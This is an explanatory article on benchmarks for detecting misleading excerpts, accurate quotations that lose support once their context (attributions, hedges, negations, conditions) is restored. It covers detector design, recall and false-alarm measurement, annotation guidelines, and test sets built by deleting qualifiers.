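# Benchmarks and cost-recall measurement for detectors of misleading excerpts

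## Misleading excerpts and how a detector finds them

A misleading excerpt is a passage copied accurately from a source that supports a claim when someone reads it alone, but not when they read it with its context. Suppose a local newspaper prints these two sentences:

> Residents claim the bridge is unsafe. The inspectors found that it may need closing if lorry traffic doubles.

Someone could quote "the bridge is unsafe" from the first sentence as evidence that the bridge is unsafe. The quotation would be exact, but the residents made that claim, and the reporter vouches only that they believe it. Someone could also quote "it may need closing" exactly from the second sentence, as evidence that the inspectors think the bridge might have to close under current conditions. Their finding is about what happens if lorry traffic doubles, and it leaves open whether the bridge has any problem today.

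The first cut is attribution stripping, which means quoting reported speech without the words that show whose speech it is. The second drops a qualifier, meaning a hedge, negation, condition or limit of scope that changes what a sentence commits its author to. Whether a cut misleads also depends on the claim the excerpt is used to support. The excerpt "it may need closing" does not mislead when it supports the weaker claim that closure is one possible outcome, because the full sentence supports that claim too. People who label test cases therefore have to judge every pair of excerpt and claim.

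Misleading excerpts are much older than language models. Advertisements for the 1995 thriller *Se7en* quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman as calling it "a small masterpiece", but he had written those words about the opening credits and gave the film a B−. Software that answers questions by quoting is newer, and it produces more quotations than any editor could check by hand. This has led to interest in detectors, which are programs that take in more of the source around an excerpt and flag the excerpt if the extra text overturns the support it seemed to give.

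### What matching the words proves

A program can confirm almost instantly that "the bridge is unsafe" occurs in the newspaper report, but that proves only that the words are there. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this limit in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which describes GopherCite, an early question-answering system from DeepMind. They trained a language model with 280 billion parameters to answer a question and attach a passage from a web page as evidence, and they constrained the output so that the passage had to be an exact string from the page. Human raters then judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the passage supported it. On a filtered set of questions that people had typed into Google, the best version passed both tests 80% of the time.

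Menick and colleagues list "misleading or cherry-picked quotations" among the limitations of this approach. They give the example of citing a study that looks convincing to someone who does not know that several other studies could not replicate the result. As a possible remedy, they suggest an opposing agent that searches for quotations against the claim.

Their example shows a wider fault than the bridge example does, because the missing evidence may sit entirely in other documents, where no detector that works within a single source will find it. But GopherCite was also open to the narrower fault, in which the missing evidence is in the same document. The raters judged whether a passage supported an answer from the passage and the title of its page. The reward model, a second model that learned to predict the raters' preferences and then steered the first, also received the passage without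 the rest of the document. Menick and colleagues deliberately withheld the rest so that the reward model would have the same information as a human user. This setup does not penalise "it may need closing", and an unknown share of the answers that passed could rest on misleading excerpts.

One count suggests that misleading excerpts can be a small share of quotations. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared several styles of cited answer, from bare quotation to free rewording. They point out that with an exact quotation, the reader only has to check whether it has lost its context. Of 1,383 citations sampled from answers that GPT-4 had assembled from quotations, three failed, all because the quotation had lost its context. In one, GPT-4 quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page where the sentence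 was part of an exam question that asked students to judge whether it was correct.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports a far higher figure for news summaries made only by copying sentences or parts of sentences. People examined 1,600 of these summaries from 16 systems and found at least one of five faults in 30.3% of them. One summary of an article about Mount Everest joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Most of the faults, though, were pronouns or connecting words with nothing left to refer to, which may confuse readers more than mislead them. Another 4.9% of summaries were misleading without having any of the five faults. A summary joins several passages, so it has more places to go wrong than a single quotation. The two figures therefore don't really conflict, and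 neither is a safe estimate for another system.

### Why dividing a question makes it worse

The risk grows when a system splits a question into parts and answers each part from a short snippet. Suppose a councillor asks whether to close the bridge. A program splits this into "Is the bridge safe?" and "What did the inspectors find?", retrieves a snippet for each, and gives each snippet alone to a separate model. The first model receives "the bridge is unsafe" and answers no. The second receives "it may need closing" and answers that the bridge may have to close. A third model combines the two answers and advises closure. Each model reads its text fairly, but none receives the words "Residents claim" or "if lorry traffic doubles". The third is the least able to detect the omission because it works only from the other models' answers, not from the newspaper.

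In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each subquestion in a separate context to reduce the influence of biasing hints in the original question, such as an answer suggested by the user. By their measures, the written reasoning became a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Accuracy averaged 81.8% over four sets of questions, against 86.0% when the model reasoned step by step in one continuous text. They retrieved no snippets, so this difference does not measure the effect of misleading excerpts. One failure they had to fix, however, was that the model wrote subquestions nobody could answer in isolation. In systems that do retrieve, a single wrong sub-answer can significantly affect the final result, according to *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval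 Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025). The paper's alternative is to pool all the retrieved sentences, which adds noise.

The clearest account of the mechanism comes from an experiment with people. Ought (2020), a research non-profit, had one participant read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and back the claim with quotations. A second reader added quotations in rebuttal. Judges who had not seen the review then rated one step of the argument at a time. In the setting that Ought analysed most closely, nine false claims out of 25 passed. Many claims, it reports, had the same structure, which it writes in probabilities. With S for the claim, q for a short quotation and t for the full review:

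P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A misleading excerpt, read alone, makes a claim more likely than not, but the full text all but rules the claim out. For example, one false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. More often, though, the judges erred because they overlooked that part of a claim had no evidence at all. Ought gave this as a cause in eight of the nine cases, and ambiguous or figurative evidence in three (a case could have several causes).

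### The detector, step by step

A detector takes a claim, an excerpt and the full source, and relies on a judgement that researchers call entailment. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the strict version, in which the claim must be true if the text is true. Worledge and colleagues trained their annotators on an everyday version from earlier work, which asks whether one could truthfully say "According to this source" and then state the claim. If a newspaper reports only that residents claim a bridge is unsafe, "According to the newspaper, residents claim the bridge is unsafe" passes this test, but "According to the newspaper, the bridge is unsafe" fails.

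To **locate the excerpt**, the program searches the source for the quoted string. If the string is missing, somebody has altered or invented the quotation, which is a different fault from a misleading excerpt, and the procedure stops. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citations, also keeps this step separate. Its prompt has the model check that the quoted words occur on the cited page, and separately that the page supports the specific proposition. When a language model selects the evidence, the wording may differ slightly from the source. The system in *Understanding before verifying* (2026) corrects substituted words and merged fragments by mapping each passage back to the source through strict text matching.

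The detector runs a local check, which is an entailment check that receives only the claim and the excerpt. Given "the bridge is unsafe", it correctly returns "supported". If it returned "not supported", the excerpt would be such poor evidence that nobody would need a detector to see it.

**Add context.** The program returns to the excerpt's place in the source and reads more of the surrounding text, which may be the rest of the sentence or the whole document. For both bridge excerpts, the full sentence is enough. In the film reviews, Ought found that a quotation of about 300 characters would sometimes have corrected a false impression that 200 could not, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Work on scientific citations has often used far less than the full document. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors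 by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the commonly used datasets contain only the abstracts of the cited papers, and it adds the full text.

**The detector runs the check again** with the same claim and instructions, so that a different verdict can be attributed to the added text. With "Residents claim" included, a competent check returns "not supported", but the detector relies on two checks per excerpt, and either can be wrong. GopherCite's raters accepted "wings" as a supported answer to the question of what drinking Red Bull gives you, although the passage plainly called the phrase a slogan. Automatic checks also vary a good deal. Metropolitansky and Larson compared two of them with their own labels on 80 claims. The verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o with a purpose-written prompt differed from their labels in five cases, while those from an older model trained specifically for entailment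 differed in 32 or 12, depending on how they set it up.

The detector compares whether the excerpt supports the claim on its own with whether it does so in context. If the excerpt supports the claim only on its own, the detector flags it. If it supports the claim both times, it passes. If it supports the claim neither time, it is an ordinary bad citation. If it supports the claim only in context, the person quoting has quoted too little, which is clumsy but not misleading.

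Metropolitansky and Larson apply much the same logic to claims that a model has extracted from a longer text. They compare the verdict on the claim as it stands with the verdict on a version that includes as much context as possible, and argue that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. Their method tests claims, but the principle also applies to excerpts. A detector needs it because every excerpt leaves out context, so a detector that flagged all missing context would flag every excerpt.

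*Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) looks for headline quotations whose meaning departs from what the speaker says in the body of the article. It compares the quotations themselves, without using a separate claim or comparing verdicts. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) looks more broadly at answers that may mislead even though they cite a real source faithfully, for instance because that type of source is unsuitable for the subject.

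### Counting what the detector catches

To score a detector, evaluators need excerpts whose true status they already know. Take an invented test with 100 excerpts, of which people who have read the sources label 20 misleading and 80 harmless:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Recall is the share of misleading excerpts that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The other 25% is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless excerpts that it flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged excerpts that are misleading, 15 of 23, or about 65%. Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because the same eight mistakes affect both, lowering precision and raising the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters to a writer whose honest quotations go through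 the detector, while precision matters to the editor who has to check each flag. Precision also falls as misleading excerpts become rarer, even if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

The meanings of "recall" and "false positive" depend on which class counts as positive, so older results need careful reading. Ought treats true claims as the positive class. Its recall of 42% for the deepest arguments is therefore the share of true claims that the judges accepted, not the share of false claims they caught, and its false positives are false claims that the judges accepted.

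An evaluation must measure how many of the misleading excerpts a detector catches, and how much extra reading and how many false alarms this involves. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. One that runs both checks against the full source every time may perform very well but require too much reading to be practical. In Ought's reviews, going from a 200-character quotation to 5,000 characters of text means reading 25 times as much. Some designs reduce the reading by sending only some of the excerpts to the second check. No single published benchmark seems to measure both recall and these drawbacks for misleading excerpts, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as claim verification and the detection of half-truths.

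## Telling a distorting excerpt from a harmless one

Anyone who builds a test set needs a rule for which omissions count. The definition of a misleading excerpt provides one, and it splits into two conditions that annotators can check separately:

1. The excerpt supports the claim when someone reads it alone.
2. The excerpt does not support the claim when someone reads it with the rest of its source.

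A source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The newspaper's report doesn't support the claim that the bridge is unsafe, because it leaves open whether the residents are right, even though nothing in it shows that the bridge is safe.

"The rest of its source" means all of it. Suppose an engineer confirms the residents' fears on the article's next page. Someone who stopped after the first sentence would call "the bridge is unsafe" misleading, but someone who finished the article would not. Labels should come from people who have read the whole source, even if the detector reads much less. If a detector flags this excerpt after reading one sentence, the flag counts as a false alarm.

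*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to news previews, each with a headline and a photograph. A language model describes what a reader would gather from the preview and then from the full article, and judges whether the difference substantially changes the nature or implications of the event. Because the test compares two general impressions, with no stated claim to check, the judgment depends heavily on what counts as substantial.

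### Hard cases

Omitting a detail is harmless when it doesn't change the claim. If the inspectors visited on a wet Tuesday, for example, an excerpt can usually drop the weather and the day. People find this easy to judge, but models may not. One model that Li and colleagues tested caught 42% of misleading previews and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. A version of that model that reasons at length before answering caught 71% but wrongly flagged 32%. Li and colleagues attribute the extra false flags to the model treating minor, benign inconsistencies as signs of deception. A test set therefore needs many harmless excerpts that visibly omit details.

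Poor emphasis is also harmless under this definition. In *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a researcher describes press coverage that ignored most of a study and picked out one small finding, that children want their parents to ask before posting about them online. The researcher didn't mind, because it was "technically true". The coverage would give a reader a poor idea of the study, but the study does support the claim.

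Some excerpts drop a qualifier that most readers would supply themselves. Suppose a source gives a bridge's traffic as 9,000 vehicles a day on average, and someone quotes it without "on average". On a very strict reading, the claim that the bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day loses its support once the qualifier is restored, because some days are quieter. But hardly anyone would have taken the claim to mean every single day. The remedy is to read the claim as an ordinary reader would in both checks, with and without the qualifier.

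Ordinary readers differ, though. A doctor who reads that a drug is safe will assume this means "at the recommended dose", but a patient may not, so the guidelines have to specify the reader. Annotators also find it hard to set aside what they know, which was one of the main difficulties in judging incomplete evidence for *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022).

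Some sources contradict themselves. Suppose a report states on page one that the inspectors found cracks and on page four that they found none, without explaining the difference. A quotation from page one meets both conditions if it accompanies the claim that the inspectors found cracks. It is reasonable to label the quotation misleading, since a reader would want to know about page four, but the fault lies in the report, and the person quoting it may have been careful. A separate tag for these cases would let evaluators score detectors with and without them.

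A journal may retract a paper in a notice on another page. The whole paper still supports the claim, so the excerpt is not misleading in this sense, however bad the evidence is. If the journal adds the notice to the paper, the notice becomes part of the source and the label changes. The dataset should therefore include the version of the source that the annotators read.

Joining separate fragments of a text can distort its meaning. A 2007 advertisement for the film *Live Free or Die Hard* quoted a newspaper as calling it "hysterically... entertaining", when the newspaper had called it "hysterically overproduced and surprisingly entertaining". Both quoted words are in the source, but a search for one continuous string would fail, and the detector would treat the quotation as altered. The detector should instead locate each fragment separately, then judge the joined text against the context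 of both. Joining fragments can also be harmless, so an ellipsis alone does not show that a quotation is misleading.

### Why the label needs a claim

In evidence to a House of Commons inquiry, the British Homeopathic Association quoted a paper as concluding that "there is some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". It left out the words that came next, which called this evidence weak because the trials were of low quality. The same excerpt gets a different label with each of these three claims:

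| Claim | Excerpt alone | Excerpt with the next words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence favours homeopathy over a placebo | Supports | Supports | Harmless |
| The paper's conclusion is favourable to homeopathy | Supports | Does not support | Misleading |
| Homeopathy cures asthma | Does not support | Does not support | Ordinary bad citation |

Labelling an excerpt without a claim means choosing one of these rows for everyone who uses the dataset. Labelling excerpt-claim pairs also provides good matched controls, which are harmless cases that resemble the misleading ones. Pairing the same excerpt with a weaker claim leaves its length, topic and wording unchanged, so a detector can't pass by learning what misleading excerpts tend to look like.

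Sometimes the person quoting states no claim, so annotators have to write one themselves. For example, advertisements for the film *Hoodlum* quoted only the word "irresistible" from a review. The critic had applied it to the lead actor's performance and judged that even he could not save the film. The excerpt is misleading if annotators write the claim as "the critic found the film irresistible", but harmless if they write it as "the critic found something in the film irresistible".

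Models may be able to help with this. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, recorded what a reader would probably conclude from each of 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had examined. Five models saw only the message and a short description of its setting. Between 84% and 97% of their conclusions were fully equivalent to the recorded ones. However, a model had helped draft the recorded conclusions before people checked them, so some of this equivalence may reflect agreement between models.

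### Neighbouring faults

Several other faults can leave a reader with the same false belief, but a checker needs different evidence to find them:

| Fault | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading excerpt | "The bridge is unsafe", as the newspaper's own finding | The rest of the same source |
| Misquotation | "The bridge is extremely unsafe" | The quoted passage itself |
| False attribution | "The bridge is unsafe", credited to a minister who never spoke about it | A record of who said what |
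| Cherry-picking among sources | One bad inspection report, without the four good ones | The other reports |
| Half-truth | "The council closed two bridges", without adding that it replaced both | Anywhere |

Researchers don't always separate misleading excerpts from other errors in reporting a source. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* defines a quotation error as any inconsistency between the cited information and its original source. A detector could do well on that task by catching wrong figures and still miss every dropped qualifier. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) covers reports that change how certain a finding is or whether it shows a cause. A journalist's own wording can introduce these distortions without any quotation.

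Attribution stripping is easy to confuse with false attribution. If a newspaper writes "Residents claim the bridge is unsafe," an excerpt that quotes only "the bridge is unsafe" and cites the newspaper has stripped the attribution. A detector can find the missing words in the cited article. False attribution would be crediting the words to a minister who never said them, in which case the article may not mention the minister.

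Cherry-picking among sources requires other articles. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, collect several outlets' reports of one event and look for important statements that a given report lacks. If I is the set of important statements in all the coverage and d is the set of statements in one article, the cherry-picked omissions are

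c = I − d

In one example, CNBC's report on Donald Trump's plan to attend the Davos economic forum leaves out that he had attended before, which Reuters mentioned. Readers could not learn this from the rest of the CNBC article, but few would form a false belief without it. The annotators rated how important each statement was to the event, not whether leaving it out would mislead readers.

Outside articles did help in judging a statement's importance. Jaradat and colleagues first used BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to sort text into categories. It classified importance correctly 62% of the time from the statement alone, and 85% of the time with 100 words from a neutral outlet's article. A larger model reached 90% with 500 words. Jaradat and colleagues had no labelled cases of cherry-picking to test the whole procedure on, so they compared the number of omissions they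 found at each outlet with two published ratings of outlets' political bias. The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was significant at the 5% level.

The boundary between a distorting excerpt and a harmless one depends on which document counts as the source. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example of cherry-picking from a German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that half of those surveyed thought ARD politically balanced and 22% thought it leaned left, but left out the 19% who thought it conservative. A detector could find the missing figure by reading the poll, but not by reading the rest of the article.

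Half-truths are broader still, because they need no quotation and the missing fact may be in any document. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a statement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which omits that the government would supply them. Existing labels often mix the two faults. The "Half true" rating from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, covers both claims that leave out important details and claims that take things out of context, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). *The Missing Parts* (2025)'s set of about 15,000 claims, PolitiFact-Hidden, also covers omissions in general.

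### Quotations in Korean headlines

*Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* comes closer to misleading excerpts because it pairs real quotations with the articles they came from. The researchers call a headline quotation "contextomized" if it changes the speaker's meaning, and "modified" if it changes only the wording. In one contextomized example, a financial expert said, "If we do not maintain our fiscal health, we may end up like Greece," and the headline read, "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon." The headline left out the condition about fiscal health and the hedge "may", much as the quotation from the bridge inspectors left out "if lorry traffic doubles".

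A lecturer in mass communication drafted the guidelines, and two journalism undergraduates practised on batches of 70 to 200 articles, discussing their disagreements each time. After eight rounds over two weeks, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 on 200 articles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then split the remaining articles, so only one person labelled each of those. The researchers kept 814 contextomized and 786 modified quotations from a random sample of 2,000 articles.

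The QuoteCSE detector learns from 69,020 unlabelled articles to represent quotations as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. Training pulls each headline quotation towards the most similar quotation in the same article and pushes it away from another quotation in that article and from quotations in other articles. A small classifier then compares the headline quotation with its nearest match and predicts whether the meaning has changed.

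QuoteCSE scored 0.77 on F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. BERT, trained directly on the labelled quotations, scored 0.754. The standard errors were 0.007 and 0.006, so QuoteCSE's advantage is slim. Removing the contrast with other quotations in the same article lowered QuoteCSE's score to 0.674.

The researchers also ran QuoteCSE on 10,055 newer articles and checked by hand the 100 it rated most likely to be contextomized. About 70% of the top 20 were contextomized, and precision levelled off at around 60% further down the list.

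Many of the false positives were harmless headlines that combined separate quotations. One headline read "Prison-like conditions... Poor food". The speaker had complained in one quotation that living in Sapporo felt like being in prison, and in another that the food was poor. QuoteCSE compares the headline with only one quotation from the article, so half of the headline seemed to have no source.

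This dataset only partly fits the definition of a misleading excerpt. An excerpt has to be an accurate copy, but the headline quotations are reworded, some heavily. The researchers removed every article whose body contained the headline quotation word for word, reasoning that a string search could settle those cases. But an excerpt such as "the bridge is unsafe" would match exactly and be removed, even though it can mislead. The F1 of 0.77 is therefore evidence about detecting changes of meaning between two quotations, and performance on exact copies could be better or worse.

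### Whether intent should matter

"Intention" has two meanings in this literature. In the Korean study, it means what the speaker meant to say, which has to be considered when labeling an excerpt. Other definitions refer to the motive of the person quoting. *Beware of deception* defines a half-truth as a statement that "intentionally omits important details", and Jaradat and colleagues define cherry-picking as deliberate.

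The quoter's motive should not affect the label. Annotators can see what a quotation leaves out but rarely why, and Jaradat and colleagues did not ask their annotators to judge motive, even though the definition includes the word "deliberate". A careless cut also gives the reader the same false belief as a dishonest one. If a program chose the excerpt because its words resembled the question, there may be no motive to record.

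Motive does affect how people respond to a distorting excerpt. An editor would treat a trainee who missed a caveat differently from a campaigner who cut the same caveat from ten studies. Deliberate cuts may also be harder to detect, because someone who expects a check can choose a cut that will pass it. These are good reasons to record intent separately, where there is evidence for it.

Yi records intent separately, as informative, persuasive or distortive. But Yi defines distortive intent as steering readers towards an interpretation that the evidence doesn't warrant, which is very close to its definition of misleading. Yi reports that 73.1% of misleading messages had distortive intent, compared with none of the other messages, and suggests that such intent may be a strong indicator of a misleading message. The overlap between the definitions could produce much of that difference. Better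 evidence of motive would come from outside the message, such as a pattern of similar cuts by the same person.

### When annotators disagree

Many datasets exclude items on which annotators disagree. Jaradat and colleagues dropped items with fewer than three annotators or less than 75% agreement. Li and colleagues used two models as annotators and kept only the previews to which both gave the same label. Three people then checked the test set, and the labels matched their judgements more than 94% of the time. This check supports the labels on the previews that remained, but it did not cover those on which the models disagreed. A detector's recall on such a filtered set will probably be higher than its recall on everything an editor might see.

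A dataset can keep disputed items and still have good labels. Atanasova and colleagues settled theirs by majority vote, and their three annotators still reached 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. Yi had a human adjudicator decide the difficult cases, but cautions that the resulting labels can't represent every reader's response.

A single final label also hides what the annotators disagreed about. Suppose five people judge two excerpts, each with its claim:

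| | Excerpt alone supports the claim | Excerpt in context supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge excerpt | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Drug excerpt | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A majority vote on each question labels both excerpts misleading. For the bridge excerpt, the annotators disagree about what the source asserts, and a careful adjudicator may settle that by rereading it. For the drug excerpt, all five agree about the source, but two didn't take the excerpt to support the claim. An adjudicator can't settle that disagreement, because readers interpret the excerpt differently.

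A dataset should therefore keep each annotator's answers to both questions. Evaluators could then report recall separately for clear and disputed cases, or set their own cut-offs, as Ought did when it described misleading quotations in terms of probabilities. Annotators should judge the excerpt before they read the rest of the source, or a separate group should judge it, because someone who has read the whole source can no longer read the excerpt as a person without that context would.

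## Test sets made by deleting hedges, negations and conditions

Collecting real misleading excerpts is slow, because someone has to find each one and read its whole source. It is quicker to manufacture them. A program or a person takes an honest sentence, deletes the words that limit it, and keeps a record of the deletion, which gives annotators a likely label to confirm or reject. The procedure has six steps:

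1. Choose a sentence in the source that contains a qualifier.
2. Delete the qualifier.
3. Check that the remaining words are grammatical and read naturally.
4. Write the claim that the shortened text supports.
5. Confirm that the whole source does not support that claim.
6. Make a matched control by deleting an idle phrase of about the same length, meaning a phrase whose loss makes no difference to the control's own claim.

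The grammar check rejects some deletions of hedges. Deleting "probably" from "The filter probably removes lead" leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting "may" from "The filter may remove lead" leaves "The filter remove lead". Changing the verb to "removes" would fix the grammar but turn the excerpt into a misquotation. Deleting "may" works when the subject is plural, as in "The filters may remove lead". A generator that only deletes words will therefore favour some hedges over others for reasons unrelated to how people misquote.

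Confirming the label in step 5 takes the most labour. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) limited this labour in *MisleadQA*, a set of questions with misleading passages attached, by having two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, screen every item. A person reviewed the 266 items that at least one model flagged and removed 64. Pairs of annotators then checked a sample of 150 items from the main set, and both annotators in the pair approved 149.

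Choosing a phrase that can be deleted harmlessly also takes judgement. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) instructs annotators to count an AI-written summary as faithful even if it leaves out the number of researchers, the names of institutions or the methodology, as long as the main claim keeps its original strength. Institution names and researcher counts are usually safe to delete. Methodology is riskier, because a phrase like "in mice" describes the method but also limits the finding.

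### What each deletion changes

Suppose a water company publishes a report on a new filter. Each of these deletions leaves an excerpt that supports the claim "the filter removes lead":

| Qualifier | Full sentence | Excerpt | The claim, given the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The filter probably removes lead." | "The filter … removes lead." | Likely, but open |
| Negation | "The filter does not remove lead." | "The filter does … remove lead." | False |
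| Condition | "The filter removes lead if the water is warm." | "The filter removes lead" | Open until someone knows the temperature |

Deleting a **hedge** makes the sentence stronger. The excerpt still supports everything that the full sentence supports, such as the claim that the filter might remove lead, and it supports the flat claim as well. Only claims in the gap between the two are misleading, so whoever writes the claim has to aim for the gap. Its width depends on the hedge. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, treat "probably A" as true when A has a probability of at least 0.5:

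probably A ⇔ p(A) ≥ 0.5

On that reading, the water company could write "probably" when the filter has almost an even chance of failing. "Might" commits the company to even less, while "almost certainly" commits it to so much more that deleting the hedge would make little difference to many readers. A test set should therefore record which hedge was deleted from each case.

Deleting a **negation** usually reverses a sentence's meaning, so the full text contradicts the excerpt. But some negations apply only to the evidence. Cutting "The tests found no evidence that the filter removes lead" to "the filter removes lead" is also misleading, yet the full sentence leaves the question open, because the tests may have been too weak to show anything. A detector that flags only outright contradictions would miss this second kind of excerpt, so the dataset should tag the two kinds separately.

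With a **condition**, the label depends heavily on the rest of the source. "The filter removes lead if the water is heated first" does not by itself support "The filter removes lead." But if page four of the report states that the company always heats the water first, the two statements together do support it, and deleting the condition is harmless. Some clauses that look like conditions limit nothing. "The filter removes lead even if the water is cold" means that the filter works in cold water as well as warm, so an excerpt can drop everything after "lead" without misleading anyone about whether the filter works.

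### Cutting at the edge and cutting inside

The condition in the table comes at the end of its sentence, so deleting it leaves an unbroken run of the source's words, which a string search will find. Hedges and negations can also come at the start of a sentence, where deleting them has the same result, as in "It is possible that the filter removes lead" or "It is not true that the filter removes lead".

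The table's other deletions fall inside the sentence and leave two fragments. If the generator joins them without marking the gap, the detector rejects the excerpt as an altered quotation. Counting that as a success credits the detector with recall that a simple text search could achieve. Marking the gap with an ellipsis avoids this, but then the harmless excerpts need ellipses too, or a detector could pick out the misleading ones by their ellipses alone.

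A test set could avoid the problem by cutting only at the edges, but it would contain many conditions and few plain uses of "not" or "probably", which in English tend to stand beside the verb. It seems better to include both edge and interior cuts and report recall for each.

### What SufficientFacts measured

The fullest study of deletion in evidence texts is SufficientFacts, a test set that Atanasova and colleagues built in 2022. They started with FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, three datasets that pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia. People wrote FEVER's claims from Wikipedia sentences. VitaminC draws on edits that changed the facts in an article, and HoVer's claims need two to four sentences from different articles.

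Atanasova and colleagues used software that labels parts of speech and sentence structure to find text they could delete from the evidence while keeping it fluent. They deleted whole sentences, prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers of five types: nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and dates. Only some deletions mattered to the claim. For example, one claim was that a man had received a federal prison sentence. The evidence gave its length as four years, but the claim didn't depend on that.

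They trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on each dataset to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. (HoVer merges the last two.) They kept only cases that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence. After the deletions, they took 1,000 cases in which all three models still found the evidence sufficient, 1,000 in which all three found it insufficient, and 1,000 in which they disagreed. Three crowdworkers then judged each case, with the Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 already mentioned:

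| Models' verdict after the deletion | Annotators: sufficient | Annotators: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three: sufficient | 570 | 430 |
| All three: insufficient | 28 | 972 |
| Models disagree | 177 | 823 |

Of the 1,000 cases in which all three models judged the evidence sufficient, people found it insufficient in 430. This proportion is not a miss rate, because the researchers fixed the size of each group in advance, regardless of how common such cases were. Most of the errors came from deleting whole sentences. The models' unanimous verdict was wrong in 275 of 400 cases when a whole sentence had been deleted, compared with 155 of 600 when only part of one had.

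The models recognised that evidence had become insufficient in 63% of cases when the missing piece was part of a date, but in only 21% when it was an adverbial modifier. Subordinate clauses were the next hardest. Hedges like "probably" are adverbs, and conditions are subordinate clauses, so the models may also often miss those deletions. But the study has no separate figures for hedges or conditions, and adverbs also include words like "heavily" in "heavily revised".

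SufficientFacts also tests whether a text gives enough evidence for a claim, which is a different question from whether an excerpt misleads. For example, the sentence "The filter removes lead only from warm water" supports the claim that the filter fails in cold water. Without "only from warm water", it no longer does, so the excerpt gives insufficient evidence for that claim. The same deletion makes the text support the claim that the filter removes lead, which the full sentence does not support, so for this claim the excerpt is misleading.

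Atanasova and colleagues tried to avoid deletions that would turn supporting evidence into refuting evidence or the reverse, and negation is not among the types they removed. A model that overlooks a missing adverb may well overlook the same adverb when a detector restores it, but they did not test this. Their models date from 2018 and 2019, so the scores are of historical interest.

Their training method has aged better. It turns the deletions into extra training examples, without further annotation:

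- They delete something from the evidence in a training example. If two of the models find the result insufficient, the third model trains on it as a case of insufficient evidence.
- They add a distracting sentence from the same document, chosen because it shares many words with the claim. The evidence is still sufficient, so the original label stays.
- They present the distracting sentence alone, as another insufficient case.

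The models learned from these examples either as ordinary labelled data or through an additional objective that moves the model's internal representations of sufficient versions of the evidence closer together and those of insufficient versions further away. Both approaches improved every model on SufficientFacts. The largest gain reported is 17.8 points of F1 in the paper's abstract and 17.2 in its text, but the largest in its results table is 16.8, for BERT on HoVer (from 58.2 to 75.0). On the original fact-checking tests, the gains in the table are at most 2.6 points.

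### Negation, hedges and scope in current models

No published test seems to measure whether current models detect when hedges or conditions have been deleted from real sources. Three studies from 2026 test related skills, and their results are rather discouraging.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions that differed only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

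The result is a warning about the detector's second check, where the context restores a "not" and the verdict should change. It can't be used to estimate recall, because the models had to produce an alternative answer to an odd question, whereas an entailment check only has to compare a text with a claim.

For hedges, Hasan and colleagues generated 14,320 yes-or-no questions about "probably", "might" and "must". A typical prompt states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it follows that he might be there, which it does. Others test the invalid step from "probably" to "certain", which a reader takes when an excerpt has lost its hedge. They tested 29 models, mostly open-weight. Most leaned towards Yes or towards No whatever the logic, so Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is Yes or on those whose correct answer is No,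 whichever was lower. Only nine models beat chance on this score.

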